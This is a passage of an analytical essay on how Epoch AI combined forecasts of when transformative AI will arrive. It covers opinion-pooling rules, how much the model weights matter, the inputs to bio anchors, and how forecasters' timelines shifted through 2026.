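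The right rule for combining forecasts depends partly on whether they rest on shared or private information (Dietrich and List, *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, 2014). According to Tammet and colleagues, the geometric mean is exact when two forecasts repeat the same evidence. If their evidence is independent and they share an even prior, one should multiply the odds instead. For example, if two people each move from 50% to 25% on separate evidence, each has odds of 3 to 1 against the event. Multiplying these gives odds of 9 to 1 against, or a probability of 10%. Epoch AI's five judgments fall somewhere between these two cases, since the forecasters had read much of the same material.

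A common compromise is extremizing, which raises the combined odds to a power above one. With a power of 1.5, the combined probability from the judgments would be 15% by 2030, 61% by 2050 and 95% by 2100. Extremizing pushes every probability away from 50%, which has no special meaning for an arrival date. Epoch AI did not use this method.

Another objection is that the geometric mean of odds is vulnerable to extreme errors. One commenter on Sevilla's 2021 recommendation imagined two surveyors estimating the chance that a rented house will collapse tonight, one giving 50% and the other 0.00000000001%. The geometric mean of odds is about one in three million, which seems safe, yet few people would sleep there after the first surveyor's warning. The linear average is 25%. Other commenters replied that neither surveyor's estimate is believable for a house on the rental market, and that competent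 forecasters would almost never disagree so widely. Neyman and Roughgarden defend the geometric mean for calibrated experts, whose extreme forecasts reflect strong evidence. When an extreme forecast is more likely to be a mistake, the method gives that mistake a great deal of influence.

### Tests on resolved questions

Another commenter compared the rules on 847 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, half of which had at least 78 forecasters. One version of each rule gave more weight to recent forecasts. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better.

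| Rule | Brier score, recent forecasts weighted more | Brier score, equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.116 | 0.130 |
| Median | 0.121 | 0.134 |
| Linear average | 0.122 | 0.138 |

The geometric mean has the best score in both columns, but weighting by recency improves the score about twice as much as changing the rule does. Part of the geometric mean's advantage may come from correcting the forecasters' underconfidence, since it gives more extreme results than the linear average. In a later test on 899 questions, Sevilla extremized both rules by whatever power worked best in hindsight, and the gap between their scores shrank from 0.006 to 0.001.

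Recent studies of language models as forecasters have had mixed results. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) combined pairs of weaker models with weights learned from data, and linear pooling beat log-odds pooling for all 28 pairs. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) combined five runs of the same system and found that averaging the log odds worked better. One reason was that a failed run that returns 50% lowers a confident forecast of 95% by about 9 percentage points under linear averaging, but only about 4 under log-odds averaging. Neither these tests nor the Metaculus questions resemble a forecast about 2100, so they support the geometric mean only as a reasonable default.

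### Whether the models exclude one another

The linear average of the models has its own difficulty, because its justification requires that only one of them can be right. In the comments on Sevilla's *Literature review of TAI timelines* (2023), the forum post that announced the review, a reader pointed out that brain emulation is a separate route to TAI. It could succeed whether or not machine learning does, and TAI would arrive by whichever route came first. If the two routes were independent, with chances of 47% and 25% by 2050, the chance that at least one succeeds would be

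1 − 0.53 × 0.75 ≈ 60%.

A linear average of the two cannot exceed 47%. Sevilla replied that many of the other models, such as the outside-view ones, implicitly include emulation. That is true of a model that counts years without AGI, since AGI by any route would end the count, but not of bio anchors, which estimates the cost of training.

The objection makes little difference to the published figures because the staff gave the emulation model a weight of only 0.03. If 0.03 is the probability that the model's assumptions hold, emulation adds a separate 0.75% chance of TAI by 2050. Combining this with the average of the other four models gives 29.5%, compared with 28.9% for the linear average of all five.

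The outside-view models raise a more serious problem. Davidson's model leaves out evidence about how close AI has come to the goal, while bio anchors includes some of it. Both can be sound, Davidson's model as a prior and bio anchors as an estimate from more information. If so, one should update the prior on that information rather than give it a 28% chance of being the correct model. Epoch AI could answer that the details in bio anchors may be misleading, and that someone who rejects them has to fall back on base rates. The weights then make sense as the probabilities that the details are or aren't informative. But the combined forecast then depends mostly on the 0.50 weight given to bio anchors.

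### The combined curves, recomputed

A reader can check most of the combined figures from the review's table. For the models in 2050 the sum is

0.50 × 47% + 0.28 × 11% + 0.03 × 8% + 0.03 × 25% + 0.16 × 8% = 28.9%.

In the judgment-based forecasts, the odds of transformative AI by 2050 are 0.67 for the AI Impacts survey, 1.70 for Metaculus, 1.5 for both Samotsvety and Cotra, and 0.79 for Karnofsky. Their weighted geometric mean is 1.34, which is a probability of 57%. The recomputed medians below come from linear interpolation.

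| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models, published | 8% | 27% | 54% | 2089 |
| Models, recomputed | 6% | 29% | 51% | about 2098 |
| Judgments, published | 25% | 57% | 88% | 2045 |
| Judgments, recomputed | 24% | 57% | 88% | about 2046 |

The average for the judgments closely matches the published result, but the average for the models is off by two or three percentage points, probably because Epoch AI averaged the fitted gamma curves rather than the printed probabilities. Atkinson described the same order, fitting first and then averaging, for Samotsvety's forecast. No gamma curve passes through all three of the bio anchors figures. One that comes fairly close, counted from 2020 with shape 1.5 and scale 30 years, gives 12%, 43% and 85%, compared with 8%, 47% and 78% in the table. Using the curve's values changes the models' average to 8%, 27% and 55%, almost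 exactly the published result.

The choice of formula makes very little difference to the combined judgment-based forecasts. A linear average with the same weights gives 24%, 57% and 85%. The geometric mean for 2100 is three points higher, at 88%, largely because of Cotra's 97%, which is much further from even odds than the other forecasts. Without Cotra's forecast, the geometric mean falls to 84%.

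### Weights against method

The models disagree much more, so their average is less stable. Every row below except the first uses the printed probabilities.

| How the models combine | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Published result | 27% | 54% |
| Linear average, staff's average weights | 29% | 51% |
| Linear average, staff member with 0.83 on bio anchors | 41% | 68% |
| Linear average, staff member with 0.14 on bio anchors | 16% | 33% |
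| Linear average, equal weights | 20% | 44% |
| Linear average without bio anchors | 11% | 24% |
| Geometric mean of odds, staff's average weights | 24% | 51% |

For 2050 and 2100, the combined forecast depends more on whose weights are used than on which of the two formulas combines them. Changing from one staff member's weights to another's moves the 2100 figure by 35 percentage points. Switching to the geometric mean of odds moves it by less than one point, and the 2050 figure by about five. This contradicts Epoch AI's statement that the combined timelines are sensitive to the weights and "even more so to choice of aggregation methodology".

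The statement fits the far future better. If bio anchors gives 99.9% for a distant year and the other four models give 30%, then with a weight of 0.50 on bio anchors, the linear average is 65% and the geometric mean of odds is 95%. The models' 90% date, published as 3022, would therefore be far earlier under the geometric mean. Adamczewski found the geometric mean unusable on the AI Impacts survey because in nearly every year some respondents' fitted curves were practically at 0 or 1, which forced the combined result to 0 or 1 as well.

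The statement also holds if "methodology" includes the median, which Adamczewski chose for the survey with very low confidence that it was an improvement. A weighted median lists the models from the lowest probability to the highest and takes the probability at which the cumulative weight passes one half. For 2100, the three outside-view models have the lowest probabilities and a combined weight of 0.47, so the weighted median is the next figure, the 78% from bio anchors. With equal weights, the median is 21%. A small change in the weights can move the median from one group of models to the other, so using it makes the result depend even more on the weights.

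All these changes have a disproportionate effect on the median, the date readers are most likely to remember, because the models' published curve rises slowly there. It reaches 50% in 2089 and only 54% in 2100, a rise of about one percentage point every three years. Lowering the whole curve by three points would make the median about eight years later. The staff member who trusted bio anchors most would get a median around 2067, and the one who trusted it least would get one well after 2100. The judgments' curve rises by about 1.6 points a year between 2030 and 2050, so a three-point change there moves the median by only two years.

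### The missing weight between the families

Epoch AI stopped at two combined curves and never said how much weight each should get. Commenting on Sevilla's post, Vasco Grilo noted that the medians are 44 years apart, with a midpoint of 2067, and asked whether the team had considered this question. A reader who wants a single forecast has to choose the weight. With a linear average of the two published curves and interpolation between the listed years, the result is:

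| Weight on the models | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | about 50% | about 80% | about 2051 |
| 50% | 42% | 71% | about 2064 |
| 75% | about 35% | about 63% | about 2078 |

It isn't clear that anyone should average the model-based and judgment-based forecasts. If the models are priors and the judgments posteriors, as Epoch AI roughly classed them, averaging the two counts the models twice, and the judgments alone are the better summary. Averaging makes sense for someone who thinks the forecasters gave the models too little weight, perhaps because they relied too much on recent progress.

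If the models' forecasts are read as a prior and the judgments as a posterior, the gap between them can also be measured by the strength of evidence needed to move from one to the other. Going from the models' 27% by 2050 to the judgments' 57% raises the odds from 0.37 to 1.33, which takes evidence about 3.6 times as likely if TAI arrives by 2050 as if it doesn't. For 2100 the factor is about six. A factor of 3.6 is fairly modest, and a few years of surprising progress could provide that much evidence, even though the 44-year gap between the medians looks enormous. But nobody knows whether the forecasters reasoned this way. Epoch AI could not tell whether they had rejected the models' methods or accepted them with different inputs, and suspected that most had extrapolated from recent machine learning and made little use of outside views.

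## How the forecasts look in December 2026

Transformative AI (TAI) has not arrived, so nobody can yet score the ten arrival curves, and even a known arrival date would not show which curve was best. If TAI came in 2032, a forecaster who had given it a 30% chance by then would look better than one who had given it 10%, but either could have been right about the chances. For now, people can check whether a model's inputs came true, whether early predicted dates have passed, and whether forecasters have changed their minds. Changed forecasts are weaker evidence than outcomes because the same news can influence many forecasters at once, and they may later reverse their views.

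The forecasts have barely been tested so far. Samotsvety's own aggregate gave a 10% chance of AGI by 2026, and the year is nearly over without it. Well-calibrated 10% forecasts should turn out this way nine times in ten. In the yearly version of Davidson's semi-informative priors, six more years without AGI lower the chance for the next year from 1/364 to 1/370 and leave a 10/379, or 2.6%, chance of AGI in the ten years to 2036.

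### The inputs of bio anchors

Bio anchors carried half the weight among the models, so its inputs matter most. One input is the growth of effective computation, which is the amount of computation developers can afford multiplied by the efficiency of their algorithms. In February 2026, Scott Alexander reviewed the model's record in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* on Astral Codex Ten. He used a 2025 report card by John Crox, which compared Epoch AI's measurements with the assumptions of Cotra and of Davidson, whose 2023 successor to bio anchors accounts for AI speeding up AI research.

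| | Expected growth per year | Measured growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Computation for the largest training runs | about 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Effective computation | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

The 2.8 is the expected total divided by the expected gain from algorithms. Cotra and Davidson came close on spending and the price of computation but left out the growing length of training runs. Algorithms account for about three quarters of the error on a logarithmic scale. At the measured pace, developers make as much progress in five years as the assumptions implied they would make in nine.

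Cotra had warned that algorithms were the least researched part of the model. The estimate rested mainly on a study of image classifiers, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 system halved every 16 months. Cotra lengthened this to between two and three years, reasoning that progress would be faster on a narrow task with a clear benchmark than towards a transformative model. This made the estimate less accurate, since a threefold yearly gain means halving in under eight months, and even 16 months would have been too slow. According to Alexander, later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks, where easy gains remain, than on tasks like image classification.

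The effect on dates is large. GPT-3, the most advanced AI of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train. The table below shows when training compute, growing at a constant rate from that point, would reach each of Cotra's estimates of the amount TAI requires.

| Hypothesis | FLOP required | Date at 3.6-fold a year | Date at 10.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 2029 | 2025 |
| Short horizon | 10^32 | 2036 | 2029 |
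| Genome | 10^33 | 2038 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 2041 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 10^37 | 2045 | 2034 |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 2052 | 2037 |

Cotra's own dates are later than those in the third column because growth in her model slows after 2025 and eventually reaches limits. The measured pace may not last either. Still, when Crox put Epoch's measurements into Davidson's model, the forecast date moved from 2043 to 2030.

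This is a real but partial success for the structure of the model. Crox corrected how fast computation grows, but nobody has measured how much of it TAI requires. Developers have reached the computation required by only one hypothesis, the lifetime estimate, which had a weight of 5%. By the arithmetic above, they passed it around 2025, and TAI did not follow. Alexander calls the original median in the 2050s implausible by comparison with what forecasters believe now. His judgment may well be right, but no outcome has confirmed it.

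### Whether the method was sound

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, had rejected the whole approach. He saw no reason to think that the computation in brains, or in evolution, reveals how much an AI developer will need. He also argued that new ideas could make the calculation irrelevant, much as they let many people build an aeroplane in 1920 when nobody could in 1900. If deep learning alone would take until the 2050s, he expected researchers to look for something better and probably find it sooner.

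Alexander answers that no such break has occurred. Progress since 2020 has come from more computation and steadily better algorithms, as Cotra assumed. But Yudkowsky's argument required only that either a new paradigm emerge or deep learning succeed early, and Alexander grants that deep learning's early success made Yudkowsky's conclusion about dates basically right.

A critic of Alexander's account thought it was too kind to Cotra. Averaging several estimates cancels their errors if each is a noisy measurement of the same quantity, but not if the process that produced them has no connection with that quantity. The evolution estimate, which consists mostly of computation in nematode worms, looked to the critic like a sign of this problem. The critic also pointed to models that use extra computation while answering, which spread from 2024 and brought large gains without the usual hundredfold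 increase in training, and argued that this was the kind of change Yudkowsky had meant. Others replied that such gains soon become expensive and are small compared with the many powers of ten that training has contributed.

The dispute over the estimates matters less for the date than it seems to, because at the measured growth rate, a 1,000-fold error in the required computation moves the date by about three years. If the requirement falls anywhere in Cotra's range, growth this fast soon reaches it. Yudkowsky's objection is strongest against the assumption that enough computation would suffice. Some necessary ability might not come from more computation at all, in which case the growth rate can't be used to predict the date.

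### Epoch's own models

After the 2023 review, Epoch AI built its own models. The Direct Approach, also from 2023, replaces the comparison with brains with scaling laws, which describe how a language model gets better at predicting text as its training computation grows. It estimates how much computation a model would need to produce text the length of a scientific paper that is indistinguishable from a person's writing, and treats that amount as a rough upper limit on what TAI would require. The median date for TAI was 2036 with Epoch's inputs and 2065 with inputs from superforecasters, people with excellent records on shorter-term questions. The method was the same, so the whole 29-year difference comes from beliefs about things like investment and algorithms.

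GATE, which followed in 2025, is an economic model for studying how automation and growth might reinforce each other, whereas the 2023 review covered only when transformative AI might arrive. In the model, investment buys computation, computation automates tasks, and the added output pays for more investment.

### How the forecasters moved

Metaculus provides the best record of how one source's forecast has changed over time. Its question *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) had a median of April 2030 in a copy from February 2025. By late October 2025 the median was June 2033, as displayed beside a related question by Anthony (2020). In the second half of 2026, Metaculus listed 8 November 2030.

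| Date of forecast | Median | Middle half of the probability |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 (used in the review) | 2039 | |
| February 2025 | April 2030 | October 2026 to April 2038 |
| October 2025 | June 2033 | October 2028 to June 2045 |
| Second half of 2026 | November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 |

Many individual forecasters followed the same path. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* charts repeated forecasts by prominent researchers and forecasters, using a shared definition that fits some of the forecasts only loosely. Most people in the chart moved their forecasts earlier between 2023 and 2025. During 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, the forecaster Peter Wildeford and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei moved theirs later, and only Benjamin Todd moved his earlier. Everyone in the chart who updated between January and April 2026 moved their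 forecast earlier again. A forecast that moves three years later and then back within two years is a poor guide to the exact date, whatever the reasons for each change.

The forecasts in AI Impacts' surveys changed more abruptly. The median forecast for when machines will outperform people at every task was 2061 in the first survey, according to Sarma and colleagues, and had barely moved by 2022, but a year later it was 2047. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the next survey, from 2024, and its title includes the words "sooner than we thought".

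Ege Erdil, whose phase-transitions model had a median more than two centuries away, may have moved furthest. In November 2026 Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, gave a median of 2040 for full automation, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel 2026). That is twelve years before the bio anchors median. A model's output can differ from its maker's overall opinion, but Erdil had defended the model's cautious forecast at the time. Forecasters on Metaculus put the chance that mind uploading comes before AGI at 0.5%, which supports the staff's decision to give the whole brain emulation model almost no weight.

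Not all forecasters have moved to the early 2030s. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed LEAP, its panel of experts and superforecasters, in April and May 2026. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) gives the panel's median for AGI as 2050. The definition is demanding, since AI must surpass the top 10% of experts on 90% of non-physical tasks at no more than five times the cost of a person. That explains some of the twenty-year difference from Metaculus, but probably not all of it.

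### Forecasts that have come due

Short-term forecasts by the same kinds of people have begun to resolve, and most predicted slower progress than occurred. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares these forecasts with the outcomes. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but they had reached $100 billion by July. Most forecasters expected AI to reach 80% reliability by the end of 2026 on software tasks that take a person three hours, and it did so in April. Todd, a LEAP panellist more optimistic than most, forecast a year-end score of 32% on the mathematics test FrontierMath, but the score was 94% by September.

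The largest error came from AI Impacts, a group that the 2023 review included. In its 2024 survey, the median date for AI to solve a major open mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that an AI had solved one of these problems, on the equations of fluid flow. One early success does not refute a median forecast, since half the probability lies before the median date. But a 28-year error is a reason to suspect that the same survey's forecasts of human-level AI are also too late.

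Forecasters did better on the economy. Todd and most others expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there has been none. So people have underestimated what AI can do on well-defined tasks, but their record is much weaker evidence of how soon those abilities will transform the economy, the change that defines TAI.

Kokotajlo, whose forecast Epoch AI left out of the review as too thinly explained, has one of the better records. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by Kokotajlo, Lifland and others, contains many predictions with specific dates. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own work in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. The scenario thus overestimated the pace of progress, while most forecasts underestimated it. But even *AI 2027* underestimated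 revenue. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

### Which definitions current AI meets

TAI in Karnofsky's sense has not arrived, because AI has had no large effect on output or employment. Current AI also falls short of the high-level machine intelligence in the AI Impacts surveys, which covers every task, including physical ones. One of Erdil's predictions for 2027 is that AI will control robots to do simple chores, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. Most physical work would still not be automated.

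Whether AI can already do office work is less clear. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel rejects the idea that a system such as GPT-6 could already automate all white-collar jobs, because current models lack basic abilities to learn that people use at work. If he is right, these models also fall short of the LEAP panel's definition. The Metaculus questions on "weakly general" AI and general AI both remain open, and the median forecast for weakly general AI is September 2027.

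The adversarial Turing test that Samotsvety forecast needs judges, human rivals and agreed rules, so ordinary use of chatbots cannot show whether an AI would pass it. Some predictions have no test at all. The *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its list of predictions with "AGI 2027" but, as Lee complains, gives no definition that would let anyone score it a year later.

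### The range of views

Recent forecasts from people who follow AI closely run from 2027 to about 2050. Much of the disagreement concerns what happens once AI can do AI research.

The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using it. One reason for the change was that the length of coding tasks AI can complete seemed to be doubling about every four months, rather than the five and a half he had assumed. The group's forecasts became only slightly earlier in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026).

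Then METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and that AI accounted for most of the increase. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. They now expect that a "superhuman AI researcher", which could replace a company's entire human research staff, will arrive in 2027. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

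There are reasons to be cautious about the group's large reaction to the METR estimate. Even under the most aggressive version of the group's model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 was less than 4%. With such a large mismatch, either the model or the measurement may be wrong, and METR would not have been surprised if the true rate were only 1.3 times the historical one. Several of the group's simpler extrapolations also reach late 2027 or 2028, but some of these rely on companies' own reports of how much AI helps them, so they are not fully independent checks.

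Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026). He adds that people who changed their minds over the METR report should have done so months earlier. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), Mowshowitz reports that Christiano, an alignment researcher, gives a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, AI powerful enough to overthrow a government will exist within a year.

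In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to equal the best human experts in every field by 2030. A few months earlier, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. The argument starts from mathematics, where AI went from struggling with high-school competitions in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem two years later. The philosopher Toby Ord had objected that AI proves theorems but shows little sign of asking deep questions or founding new fields. Patel answers that this limitation matters less in AI research, where developers mostly want to make training cheaper or models better, and can do so by patiently trying and combining known ideas.

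On Patel's view, the next step is that automated researchers improve the algorithms, the better AI improves them further, and years of progress fit into months. Erdil doubts this, pointing out that the supply of computation and real-world data would stay roughly fixed meanwhile, and sees too little evidence that better algorithms alone could sustain the process through many powers of ten. Erdil puts the chance of such an explosion, with AI surpassing every human expert, at around 20% before 2029. Kokotajlo puts it above 50% and expects that once AI does the research, weaknesses such as current models' need for large amounts of data will disappear quickly.

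The inputs to Bio anchors were too low because algorithms improved faster than Cotra assumed, but developers were also increasing the computation they used 3.6-fold each year. It is unclear from the measured trend how much of that improvement would continue if computation stopped growing, so the trend is consistent with both Erdil's median of 2040 and Kokotajlo's expectation of a much earlier date.
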